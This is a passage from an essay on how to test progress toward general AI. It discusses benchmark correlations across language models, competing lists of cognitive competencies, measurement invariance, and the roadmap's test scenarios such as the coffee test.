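Richard Loosemore, who had made similar arguments about complex systems, agreed with the post and thought the problem was more fundamental. He expected that a slight improvement in a system's behaviour would sometimes require a completely different mechanism, rather than the small change developers hope for. A team that reached such a point would get stuck without knowing why.

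His remedy was to ask for a developmental history. He would take a coffee-making robot seriously only if it could show how it had learned the skills that led up to making coffee. Goertzel thought this was sensible but that such a history would be easy to fake, because a programmer could build in the finished skill and have the system reveal it gradually, as if it were learning.

A system can imitate learning by revealing built-in skills on a schedule if its programmer knows the curriculum. This is much harder if an examiner decides on the day to teach it an invented board game and then changes the rules. A learning history is therefore weak evidence when the developer supplies it and better evidence when an outsider controls what there is to learn.

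### Compression as a test

A reader named Josh Jordan asked why the Hutter Prize, a text compression contest, was not already a test that nobody could game. To compress text well, a program has to predict what comes next, and good prediction seems to require some understanding. Goertzel accepted that a human-like mind linked to a compressor would probably do very well. But he objected, as he had to the Loebner Prize, that small gains would come from minor adjustments to existing compressors, and that perhaps nothing feasible lay between those adjustments and a human-like mind.

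Franz (2015), in *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning*, tried to fill that middle ground. He took up the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's joke that AI research is like trying to reach the moon by climbing a tree, where the climber can report steady progress all the way to the top. To avoid this, Franz proposed requiring generality from the beginning. A system should solve every compression problem up to some low level of complexity before it moves on to harder ones, and its partial progress is the level it has reached.

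In Franz's scheme, a computer runs all programs up to a given length and collects the strings they produce. The system under test then has to find a short program for each string. Its score on a string is the number of bits it saves divided by the number the best known program saves. For example, if the best known program for a 1,000-bit string has 100 bits and the system finds one with 550, the system saves 450 bits to the best program's 900 and scores 0.5. The system's score for that maximum program length is its average over all the strings.

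No specialised compressor does well on this test, because the strings have no common pattern to exploit. But a brute-force search through all short programs would get a perfect score at the lowest levels and then become too slow to continue, since each extra bit doubles the number of programs. This closely resembles Dreyfus's tree. Franz acknowledged the growth and wanted the eventual compressor to use quite different methods, but the score alone would not show which methods a compressor used. His measure also assumes that compression is the core of intelligence. Goertzel did not object to measures of this type. He agreed that progress is quite measurable for people who accept a particular approach, and doubted only that a measure could be based on a system's accomplishments alone.

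Later developments supported Jordan's question more than the answer he got, because there turned out to be a wide range of ability between a slightly better compressor and a human-like mind. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, a skill that text compressors also need. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, describes how models trained this way on largely unsorted web text overtook specialised models on one language task after another.

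### Does the argument excuse poor results?

Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that developers shouldn't worry too much about producing impressive intermediate results. Two-thirds of a human brain may not be much use, they wrote, and the same may be true of two-thirds of an AGI.

Any team can make this excuse. A team with eight of the ten components and a team whose design will never work can both blame their poor results on the missing parts. Goertzel and Wigmore denied that they wanted to avoid tests, and there is no reason to doubt them, but a funder also needs to know what result would count against the project.

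Progress within a single approach may be measurable, because a team can say in advance what each component should do on its own, which two or three should work together first, and what the combination should make possible. If memory and planning are both finished and the system still can't carry out a plan it made yesterday, that counts against the design. An outsider who rejects the design can still learn something from that failure, even if success would not have impressed them.

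Shortly before the 2011 post, Rohrer's *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark* took nearly the opposite view. It called for one benchmark that would give meaningful results for both rudimentary and advanced systems, partly to answer critics who thought AGI out of reach. Rohrer proposed keeping the tasks broad and gradually raising the required performance, as evolution did with animals, and even describing machines by the species they matched. Animals complicate the idea that partial intelligence is useless, since our ancestors all had to find food and avoid predators with the intelligence they had. But a rat is a complete animal with all its parts working, so it is closer to a system with ten modest components than to one with six good ones. It shows that broad, low-level intelligence can exist, but not that a half-assembled intelligence will work.

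### Scores that rise together

Language models have made it possible to check these arguments against a large number of systems with some claim to generality, which nobody could do in 2011. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 models on 12 tests covering reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. Every pair of tests had a positive correlation, meaning that models with high scores on one tended to score highly on the other. The mean correlation was 0.73, where 1 is a perfect correlation, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people taking cognitive tests.

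Ilić and Gignac then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that could explain many correlated scores. A single general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation between models, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in people. None of the tests covered spatial ability, and the researchers accept that such a narrow selection may have inflated the 66 per cent figure. They also leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only acquired knowledge.

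Broader collections of tests show a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings that different benchmarks produce. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 across categories. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this agreement to combine many benchmarks into one general scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together.

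Benchmark scores agree partly because newer models do better at almost everything, which raises every correlation. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) removed this trend by comparing each model's scores with those expected for its release date. The share of variation explained by the largest common factor in five benchmarks then fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so models that beat expectations on one benchmark still tended to beat them on the others. These figures are rough because they come from only 19 models. On a set of four benchmarks, Krakauer also found that the common factor's share fell from 92 per cent among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent after reasoning models arrived, but the later group had only four models.

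These results are evidence against a strict form of the 2011 argument, in which, until a general system is nearly complete, it does badly at everything and loses to a simpler program on every task. Language models were clearly incomplete when they began to overtake specialised programs, and they improved on many tests at once. Denying that language models are unfinished general intelligences would protect the strict form, but no evidence could count against it if every system that does well before it is complete is excluded for that reason.

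A better defence is that the models may be a huge version of Goertzel's grab-bag. Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and improving it raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for each. Epoch AI found a hint of the contingent world in its own data. The largest pattern after general capability separated out models that were good at acting on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of the models with this profile were versions of Anthropic's Claude, which fits the company's emphasis on coding. The pattern was only borderline significant.

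Even a common factor that reflects one deep ability would not show where the halfway point to human level is. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that saying how large an improvement is requires a scale on which one unit always means the same amount, as a degree Celsius does. No measure of AI capability has such a scale. The size of the intervals in the Epoch index depends on its modelling assumptions. Like the share of courses passed, the index can rank models but doesn't show how far apart they are.

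### High averages and severe gaps

None of this refutes a weaker form of the argument, which is that an incomplete system can be excellent at many things, but a few missing abilities can still keep it from doing what people do. In the toy model, such a system has a high average and a low product.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) again found a general factor in an analysis of 156 models, but models also failed tests that people find easy. In one of these tests, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. Eleven people working from images, with no record of their moves, scored 0.96 out of 1 on the easy version and 0.88 on the hard one. The models, all from 2025, received a full record of past moves, but several still scored close to zero on the hard version with images.

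Unlike the people, who had trouble remembering, the models had trouble using information that was in front of them. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added text to the images, although the text contained nothing new about the boxes. The model could meet the task's other demands, but this one weakness had lowered its score, as one would expect if performance depends on abilities multiplied together.

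Comparisons with people show the same unevenness on a larger scale. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) starts from the observation that most people solve abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single measure of ability cannot account for both patterns, so the paper estimates four abilities for models and for groups of people ranging from average adults to committees of experts. Using data up to the end of August 2026, it places the best models above every human group on scientific knowledge and below the experts on abstract puzzles. The estimates are shaky because only 6 per cent of the possible scores exist and four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

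That analysis also tested both ways of combining abilities on real scores. In the version its developers kept, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. They also tried multiplying the abilities, so that a benchmark requires all the abilities it draws on at once, but the calculation did not converge. With so little data, this failure is better evidence that such a model is hard to fit than it is evidence about how abilities combine.

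Researchers don't agree on how many abilities there are to combine. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), an earlier study of 29 models found three factors, the largest being comprehension, while Ilić and Gignac found one. According to *ADELE technical blog*, this conflict suggests that the method's preconditions are not met. One of them is that the tests cover most relevant aspects of intelligence. A general factor can look strong only because the tests that would have ranked the models differently were left out.

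### Evidence that would separate the two forms

Public benchmarks can't decide between the strict and the weaker form, because developers can prepare for each one. In the 2011 comments, Goertzel himself described a better test, in which examiners would give several systems a wide variety of unannounced tasks and watch them learn. He thought this might defeat both narrow programs and collections of them, which would make it an exception to the claim that every test favours narrow AI. He predicted that most general systems would do very poorly until they reached a critical level of completeness, then make a large jump and improve steadily after that.

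As a related check, Epoch AI proposes finding an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data and seeing whether scores on it correlate with general capability. If they do, the deep world becomes more likely. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which biases the choice of benchmark.

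Both proposals would be more informative if some of the new tasks depended mainly on one ability and the others required several at once. For comparison, a second team could write a special-purpose program for each task on a modest budget and in a short time.

The strict form predicts that successive general systems will stay near the bottom on the single-ability tasks, losing to the simple programs, until they are almost complete. The weaker form predicts that they will improve on these tasks as each ability arrives, and will often beat the simple programs. Both forms predict late and sudden progress on the combined tasks, so results on those tasks can't distinguish between the two forms. The combined tasks can still show whether the weaker form is needed. Suppose a system succeeds 90 per cent of the time on each of three abilities tested alone. If its failures are independent, it should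 succeed on about 73 per cent of tasks that need all three. A result near 73 per cent would need no further explanation, but 20 per cent would mean that getting the abilities to work together is a separate problem.

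## Choosing the competencies to test

A tester has to decide which abilities, called competencies by researchers, to test before writing some tasks that depend mainly on one and others that need several. A competency is an ability, such as physical reasoning or episodic memory (memory of particular events), that can be used in many different tasks.

For their 2012 roadmap, Adams and colleagues listed competencies before they looked for tasks. They warned that testers who start from an environment tend to choose a narrow set of tasks that suits it. For example, a laboratory with a simulated kitchen could easily write fifty tasks about fetching cups and stacking plates, but none that requires the system to keep a promise from last month or notice that a guest is offended. Adams and colleagues also considered football, the game played in the robot competition RoboCup, too narrow for a test of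 AGI. Some RoboCup leagues do make results easier to compare than in most robotics projects, because they give every team the same commercial robot and let them change only the software.

A list of competencies also helps testers compare tasks from different environments. Remembering which chest the balls are in and remembering which corridor of a video game is a dead end both need spatial memory, though the tasks look unrelated.

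### Three lists

Adams and colleagues put together a list of 14 competency areas in discussions around the 2009 workshop. They called it a rough heuristic because cognitive science could not yet support a nearly complete list. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that underlies most clinical intelligence tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework, draws more widely on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to define ten "faculties". Eight are basic, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that use several basic faculties at once.

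The table matches the three lists by subject. "Within" marks a subject that has no heading of its own in that list.

| Subject | Adams and colleagues, 14 areas | Hendrycks and colleagues, 10 domains | Burnell and colleagues, 10 faculties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senses | Perception | Visual processing; auditory processing | Perception |
| Movement and other output | Actuation | Speech, writing and images within other domains; no motor skill | Generation |
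| Attention | Attention | Within reasoning and working memory | Attention |
| Memory | Memory | Working memory; long-term memory storage; long-term memory retrieval | Memory |
| Learning | Learning | Within long-term memory storage | Learning |
| Reasoning | Reasoning | On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning; problem solving |
| Planning | Planning | Within reasoning | Executive functions |
| Knowledge | Within memory | General knowledge | Within memory |
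| Language | Communication | Reading and writing ability | Within perception and generation |
| Mathematics | Quantitative | Mathematical ability | Within reasoning and problem solving |
| Dealing with others | Social interaction | Within several domains | Social cognition |
| Understanding minds, including one's own | Modelling self and other | Theory of mind within reasoning | Metacognition; theory of mind within social cognition |
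| Emotion and motivation | Emotion; motivation | Partly within knowledge and visual processing | Goal setting within executive functions |
| Creativity | Building and creation | Partly within memory retrieval | Partly within executive functions |
| Speed | None | Speed | Outside the list |

The lists differ most on abilities that depend on a body. The roadmap includes touch, smell, tool use and navigation. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude touch and motor skill because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and actuators. A system could therefore get full marks on their tests and still fail the coffee test. Burnell and colleagues count motor control as one kind of output but don't cover touch and smell in detail, because they think it is unclear how important these senses are for intelligent behaviour.

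Only the roadmap lists creativity under its own heading, which covers building things, inventing with words and forming new concepts. Adams and colleagues would hesitate to call a system human-level if it answered questions far better than Watson but couldn't form a new concept when it needed one. Burnell and colleagues left creativity out because judgements of quality are subjective and because producing new and useful things may be part of intelligent behaviour in general. They do test some of its components, such as the ability to produce many different ideas.

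Hendrycks and colleagues do not treat social skills as a separate domain. They place empathy under common sense, reading faces under visual processing, and inferring other people's beliefs under reasoning. Their list of narrow abilities covers understanding people better than dealing with them, because it omits cooperation and negotiation, which Burnell and colleagues list as social skills.

Areas with similar names can also require very different abilities. The roadmap's quantitative area consists of counting, arithmetic with small numbers, comparing quantities and measuring with simple tools, while the mathematical domain of Hendrycks and colleagues extends to calculus.

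### How Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory groups abilities

The theory is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It groups abilities by how people's test scores vary together. When a large group of people takes many short tests, scores on most pairs of tests correlate. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed a single general factor, *g*, to explain this.

Scores on some tests are more strongly correlated than scores on others. People who can repeat a long string of digits backwards are usually also good at keeping a shuffled list of letters in mind, but they are less reliably good at judging a melody. Factor analysis groups strongly correlated tests into broad abilities, such as working memory and auditory processing. Each broad ability contains narrower ones, and general intelligence is at the top of the hierarchy.

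Hendrycks and colleagues call Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory the most empirically validated model of human cognition. It draws on more than a century of factor analysis, and they report that almost all major individually administered intelligence tests have been revised towards it since the late 1990s. They also cite published criticism of the theory.

The method finds only abilities on which people differ, which limits its use for AI tests. If everyone in the sample knows that a glass bottle breaks when it falls on concrete, their scores on that question are identical and cannot correlate with anything. The analysis will miss the ability, though a machine may well lack it. Hendrycks and colleagues include this question under common sense, so they did not rely on score patterns alone. Burnell and colleagues also drew on studies of patients, which can reveal an ability that every healthy person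 has.

### Whether the grouping holds for machines

The main objection to using human categories is that abilities that go together in people need not go together in machines. The programs in Goertzel's example could solve verbal analogies but do nothing else useful. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernandez Orallo, 2012) discusses a program that did fairly well on whole IQ tests, which a third-year undergraduate had written in about a quarter of a semester. Dowe and Hernandez Orallo did not think the program was intelligent. Psychologists had spent over a century refining the tests for people, and nobody had checked that the tests worked on anything else.

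The technical name for what is missing is measurement invariance, which means that test items measure the same thing in different groups. *Position* (2025), a paper against giving human tests to AI, describes it as a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. Researchers usually check it with a model in which a score on item *i* depends on an underlying ability η:

score*ᵢ* = τ*ᵢ* + λ*ᵢ*η + ε*ᵢ*

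Here λ is the loading (how strongly the item depends on the ability), τ is a starting level, and ε is noise. The weakest form, configural invariance, requires only that the same items belong together in both groups. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance requires equal starting levels as well.

Suppose a person's expected score on an analogy test is 50 + 10η, where η is reasoning ability measured in standard deviations above the human average. If the formula for machines is 80 + 10η, a machine with average reasoning scores 80 and looks three standard deviations better than it is. If the machines' loading (the number multiplying η) is zero, their scores contain no information about their reasoning. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore treats direct comparisons between groups as uninterpretable until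 researchers have shown scalar invariance, meaning that the same formula holds for both groups, or its equivalent for rating scales.

Recent checks on language models have mostly used questionnaires about personality and attitudes. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews several of them, including one in which Dorner and colleagues gave three models a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not form the five groups that human answers form. The answers could still pass a standard check of internal consistency. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match how the models behaved in realistic tasks,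 and some correlations were negative.

Some results are better. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) covers models that imitate particular people based on information about them. Gemma-4-31B's answers to a Big Five questionnaire repeatedly grouped the questions the way human answers do. Other models often matched the human grouping only after the researchers removed some questions, and Qwen 3.5 Plus failed to match it in one condition. But this is only configural invariance, and one would expect a model imitating people to reproduce some of the patterns in their answers.

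None of these studies tested cognitive abilities. A habit of agreeing with everything can distort a model's description of itself on a questionnaire, but it doesn't help the model recall a list of words. The failures are a reason to check cognitive tests, but they do not show that those tests fail too. The closest evidence on abilities comes from two factor analyses of benchmark scores, one of which found one factor and the other three. It is therefore an open question whether cognitive tests have even configural invariance.

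One alternative is to group the competencies using machines' own scores. In *Defining Intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) describe AGI as what the performances of artificial systems have in common. They conclude that the evidence so far supports artificial achievement and expertise more than artificial intelligence. This method would avoid borrowing categories from people, but the resulting list might change with every generation of models, and it could include only abilities that someone had already thought to test.

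Defenders of human categories can reply that they are listing requirements. To reach the human level, a system has to remember last week's events because people can, whether or not memory and reasoning are linked in machines. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues accept that some human processes may be irrelevant to machines and offer their taxonomy as a practical starting point. Dowe and Hernandez Orallo themselves were certain that psychologists could assemble a varied set of tests that the average person would pass and the student's program would fail.

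This reply justifies the lists but rules out short tests. A clinical psychologist can estimate a patient's working memory from a few brief exercises because performance on them usually reflects the rest of the ability. A tester can't assume this of a machine, and so needs separate tasks for each narrow ability, in several formats. Hendrycks and colleagues partly do this by dividing their domains into dozens of narrow abilities. They usually treat success on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient evidence for an ability.

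### What counts as having a competency

An assistant that correctly answers a question about a conversation from three weeks ago may have formed a lasting memory, or its software may have added the whole conversation to the prompt. Researchers disagree about whether the second case counts as memory.

Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". Developers use a system's strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another, which can make the system look more general than it is. Their main example is the context window, the text a model can take in at one time. Developers put entire codebases or long histories into it because the model can't store what it learns. This is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and doesn't extend to work that builds up over days or weeks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, even though GPT-5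 handles long documents much better.

The other contortion is search. Models sometimes produce confident but false statements, so developers connect them to a search tool that finds relevant documents before the model answers. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that search hides two separate weaknesses. The model can't reliably retrieve what it learned in training, and it has no updatable store of its own experiences.

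Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, judge a system by what it accomplishes, not how. Their taxonomy does not separate short-term from long-term memory, because those are mechanisms of the human brain that may not exist in a machine. They also recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, rather than the model alone, since the human brain also has specialised parts that work together. Testing the model alone may be impossible, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may not be separable, and the results would not show how the product performs.

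They admit that, as a result, the intelligence testers attribute to a model will depend on its harness, which is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory. As a minimum safeguard, they propose giving the human participants the same tools.

The two approaches conflict less over memory than they seem to. Hendrycks and colleagues object to current workarounds because they fail under demands that human memory can meet. They accept added parts in principle, and suggest that long-term memory could be a module that keeps adjusting the model. A tester can include those demands without inspecting the mechanism. For example, a user could tell an assistant on Monday to use a new format for balance sheets, give it three weeks of unrelated work, and then ask for a balance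 sheet without mentioning the format. A system that searches its notes only when someone asks about the past will probably get this wrong. If another system gets it right reliably, after thousands of other conversations and at a reasonable cost, it is hard to name what it lacks, even if its memory is a file on a disk, since people also rely on diaries.

Search is harder to settle in this way, since looking a fact up and knowing it are different abilities. The simplest solution is to test the system with and without the tool. If it answers 90 per cent of history questions correctly with search and 60 per cent without, the first figure measures what the product can do and the second measures its memory for facts. If a company doesn't let outside testers switch search off, their results measure only the two abilities combined and should be labelled that way.

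### Why the roadmap has no order of competencies

Adams and colleagues left their list of competencies unordered. They had drawn on theories of child development and considered starting with the abilities that children develop first, but different research programmes pursued the same competencies in very different orders. Developmental robotics and deep learning often started with perception and movement, while researchers who built systems on formal logic found it more natural to start with language and inference. Any fixed order would have made one group look advanced and the other look as if it had skipped the basics, which would have defeated the roadmap's purpose of getting these groups to work together.

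Testers could bypass abilities that a project had not yet reached. A team working on reasoning could use an approximate substitute for vision or fine motor control, or have a person do that part. This is useful for research, but the result then applies only to the competencies that the system itself used.

The order in which humans acquire abilities would have been a poor guide to testing later language models. Children can remember yesterday's story many years before they learn calculus, but in the assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics, including calculus, and zero for storing new long-term memories. A tester who assumed the human order might have taken success at calculus as proof that the model could store such memories, and never tested for it.

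The roadmap still arranged its scenarios by the stage of human development they require. A preschool scenario comes before one based on school reading, although a system that learned from text may do better at the reading one. The order describes how children develop, so anyone using the scenarios to track progress should not assume that machines will master them in the same order.

### Coverage, separability and neutrality

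A list of competencies has good coverage if any failure at something most people can do falls under a competency on the list. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of their ten faculties will be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can, but they acknowledge that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to such tasks. One way to check a list's coverage is to collect failures from actual use and try to assign each one to a competency. If many of them don't fit any competency, the list is incomplete.

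The existing lists all have gaps of this kind. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, prefer Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, which gives bodily and interpersonal intelligence their own headings. But Gardner's eight types have no heading for memory or planning, so a tester would have to add them. Fletcher and Khan also argue that benchmarks mostly test well-specified problems, while human intelligence is often clearest when goals conflict, information is incomplete and the rules are ambiguous. Whether a test includes these conditions depends on its tasks, so a list of competencies can't fix this problem by itself.

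Some failures do not show a missing competency, so they do not belong on the list of things to test. The LessWrong post *A bad definition of AGI* describes a model that made a change its user had asked for and then, when the user asked whether the change was a good idea, said it absolutely was not. The post compares this to a hairdresser who gives you exactly the cut you wanted and then says it looks awful. The model could evidently judge the change, but it gave its judgement only when asked. The writer takes this as a sign that models lack something most people have and that nobody has yet defined. Burnell and colleagues would instead call it a propensity, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do, and they want propensities tested separately.

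Separability means that a system can have one competency and lack another, and that tests can show the difference. Burnell and colleagues separate learning from memory, for example. A system that recalls old facts but can't take in a correction has a learning problem, while one that takes in the correction and later forgets it has a memory problem. The roadmap separates competencies less carefully, listing sympathy and empathy under both emotion and modelling self and other. Overlap can also distort results. GPT-4 could not see images in the assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues, so it lost marks in visual processing, working memory and speed. Anyone reading the three results separately might think it had three unrelated weaknesses.

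A list of competencies is neutral if it doesn't favour one way of building a system. People read text by sight or touch, while language models receive it directly as data. Burnell and colleagues count this as perception, provided the system understands the text at least as well as a human reader. They leave speed off their list of faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they still want testers to measure it, since a self-driving car, for example, has to notice a hazard in time.

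Neutrality can make separability harder to achieve, because a tester who looks only at results may not know whether a system remembered a fact, looked it up or worked it out again. The tester can often find out by changing the task. A system can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as a locker number that someone mentioned once, and if no document contains the number, the system can't look it up unless it kept a record. The tester can then vary the delay before asking for the number and how many other things the system has to remember. If its answers get worse only as the delay grows, memory is the likely weakness, whatever the system's design.

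## Writing scenarios and tasks that call on the competencies

Before testing whether a system remembers a locker number, a tester has to decide how the system receives the number, what it does in the meantime and who asks for it later. A robot that overhears the number in a noisy changing room has a harder task than a chatbot that gets it in a typed sentence. If two laboratories settle these details differently, their results don't show which system has the better memory.

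### What a scenario specifies

Adams and colleagues define a scenario as "a combination of tasks to be performed within a specified environment", plus a set of assumptions about how the system interacts with that environment and the objects and other agents in it. In the locker example, the environment could be a simulated gym, the task could be to give the number a week later, and one assumption could be that speech reaches the system as text.

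Adams and colleagues use self-driving cars to show why the environment matters. The American defence research agency DARPA held a race across the desert and later a contest on city streets. Much of the desert technology was probably useful in the city, but the change of environment meant rethinking the task and its parts. Reaching the destination in nine runs out of ten is therefore a different achievement in each place. Adams and colleagues also complain that nearly every AI project with a robotic or simulated body had used its own incompatible set-up, which other groups usually couldn't repeat.

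### Eight characteristics and a rule for programmers

An environment can be fully specified and still be too simple. The roadmap takes eight characteristics of suitable environments, tasks and agents from Laird and Wray, with small changes. A robot that helps in a family home for a year would meet all of them:

1. The environment is complex, with varied objects that interact and have an internal structure. A percolator, for example, has parts that work only when someone assembles them correctly.
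2. The environment changes and is open, so the system can't rely on a fixed library of objects and events. The family may buy a machine that the robot's developers have never heard of.
3. Patterns that matter to the task exist on several time scales. Milk boils over in seconds, while the bins go out once a week.
4. Other agents affect the system's performance, such as a child who hides the spoons.
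5. Tasks can be complex, varied and new.
6. The system's interactions with its environment are complex and limited. The robot has many ways to handle a cup, but it can't see through a cupboard door.
7. The system has limited computing resources, so it can't try out every possible plan before it acts.
8. The system exists continuously over a long period, and what it learns in spring should still be useful in winter.

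Adams and colleagues expected these conditions to rule out most narrow AI from the start, though they did not consider them sufficient for a good test. They added the internal structure in the first item and the openness in the second. A simulated kitchen with 40 known objects would not be open enough, because programmers could write a routine for each object.

The roadmap also adopts a list of requirements for the system itself. The first, and the most important for a tester, is that new tasks must not require anyone to reprogram the system. Laird and Wray had asked for a fixed structure for all tasks. Adams and colleagues relaxed this because a system might change its own structure dramatically as it develops, but they insisted that the system, not its programmers, make the changes.

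A tester can enforce this rule by having developers hand over the system before they learn the tasks. If the robot fails in a flat on Monday and engineers adjust its software before it is tested in a house on Tuesday, a success on Tuesday partly reflects the engineers' work.

### The roadmap's scenarios

The published roadmap says there are seven scenarios but has headings for only six, and it never identifies the seventh. The total is seven if the virtual preschool and the robot preschool count separately, as they do in the table of example tasks. It is also seven if Nilsson's goal of automating most paid work counts as a scenario, since that goal is the end point on the roadmap's diagram of the scenarios.

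In the **video-game learning** scenario, the system has to learn many different games, including some that its developers did not know about before the competition. It gets the picture, the sound and a controller, but no access to the game's internal workings, so it has to learn how each game works by playing. It receives the game's score as a kind of pleasure or pain. The games could range from something simpler than *Pong* to three-dimensional games such as *Half-Life*, so the scenario tests vision, learning and strategy at many levels. In particular, it tests whether a system can work out which of its earlier moves led to a later success. The scenario doesn't require a robot, and the games need not involve conversation.

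In the preschool scenario, a robot or a simulated character moves between activities such as building with blocks, playing with balls, acting and talking in a circle. It should show abilities similar to a child's in perception, movement, language, social life and imagination, though it doesn't have to behave exactly like a child. Testers can adapt the many existing tests for young children. The simulated version needs no physical hardware but lacks some of the richness of a real room.

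**Reading.** The system works through the primary-school reading curriculum and takes the same assessments as the children. Even the earliest books are difficult, because the pictures tell much of the story and the system has to recognise from a single drawing that a character is running, then match that character to a name in the text. Later it has to criticise what it reads, for example by asking whether a text is fair or contains false information. The system needs no body or simulated world. Adams and colleagues admit that a book is not a changing environment, although the reader has to reason about one, and that other agents matter only if the class does group exercises.

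In a story and scene comprehension scenario, the system might read a story and turn it into a film sequence, or watch a cartoon and retell it in words. Children can work from the same material, which makes it easy to compare the system with people. Designers can leave out interaction, and with it any needs or motives the system might have. Some researchers think general intelligence can arise only in a system that has motives and acts on them. They can use this scenario to compare such systems with ones that only process what they receive.

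In the school scenario, a simulated student joins a real secondary-school class and appears on a large screen. It must progress at the rate of a human student, understand its classmates and handle the social life of the classroom. Testers assess both how it approaches problems and whether it solves them. They also survey its classmates and may check whether its presence helps or harms their learning. Designers can skip vision, speech recognition and movement because the system receives its input from the classroom as symbols. If the equipment can't produce those symbols, hidden staff may do it.

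**The coffee test.** A robot starts outside the front door of a home it has never seen. It must ring or knock, explain why it is there, wait for an invitation, find the kitchen and the coffee, make a cup to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the developers and no special knowledge of robots. Of the scenarios, this one lets designers avoid the fewest physical challenges. But a single visit does little to test the eighth characteristic, since the robot could forget everything afterward.

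The line between the part that designers skip and the system's own work is not always obvious. In the school scenario, suppose a hidden assistant sees a girl shrug and look away, and enters "does not want to answer". The assistant has then done part of the social understanding that the scenario is supposed to test. If the assistant entered only "shrugs and looks away", the system would have to interpret the movements itself.

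Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their six scenarios leave gaps, including appreciating and making art, structured social activities such as negotiation and leadership, and demanding combinations of skills such as rescue work or shopping in a real shop. A team could therefore do well in all six without being tested on negotiation.

### The coffee test as a grid

The roadmap turns scenarios into measurements by pairing competencies with tasks. Five rows in its table of examples come from the coffee test. In the grid below, two hypothetical robots have each tried every task in ten houses.

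| Competency | Task in the coffee test | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication by gesture | Follow directions that the householder points out, or follow the householder, and know which is appropriate | 9 | 3 |
| Navigation | Finish the job without bumping into people, walls, furniture or pets | 10 | 4 |
| Appropriate social behaviour | Respond properly to a wrong door, an empty house or a householder who doesn't want the robot inside | 9 | 1 |
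| Physical reasoning | Manage with incomplete or alternative equipment | 0 | 9 |
| Reasoning from examples | Learn from earlier cases which equipment works without which parts | 1 | 8 |

If neither robot has ever served a cup of coffee in the full test, a pass/fail rule gives them the same result. The grid shows that Robot A is polite as a visitor but doesn't know what to do when the equipment differs from what it expects, while Robot B understands coffee-making but seldom gets safely to the kitchen. Their developers need to work on almost opposite problems, and a buyer with a fixed workplace and odd equipment might already be interested in Robot B.

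To fill in such a grid, testers have to let the robot try each task separately. In the full test, a robot that offends the householder and is turned away at the door is never tested on using a percolator. Testers have to start some trials in the kitchen and stage others, for instance by sending the robot to a neighbour who isn't expecting it. They also need complete visits, because coordinating all the abilities is a large part of the coffee test's difficulty.

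The two rows on reasoning show how hard it can be to give each competency its own task. In the roadmap's example, a robot can use a drip pot without its top but not a percolator. The robot could work this out by imagining where the boiling water would go, or by generalising from several pots it had seen with missing lids. Its behaviour in the kitchen would be the same either way. To tell the two kinds of reasoning apart, a tester could use a type of pot the robot has never seen, so that earlier examples are of little help.

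The five rows cover only four of the roadmap's 14 competency areas. Adams and colleagues want the tasks for a scenario to cover all 14, each with its own measure of performance, but they left most of that work for later. New rows could include a second visit a month later, to test whether the robot remembers how the householder takes coffee, and a request for five cups from a pot that holds two, to test simple arithmetic. Creativity would be much harder to fit in, so one scenario may not be enough for the whole list.

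### Why broad task families are better than single tasks

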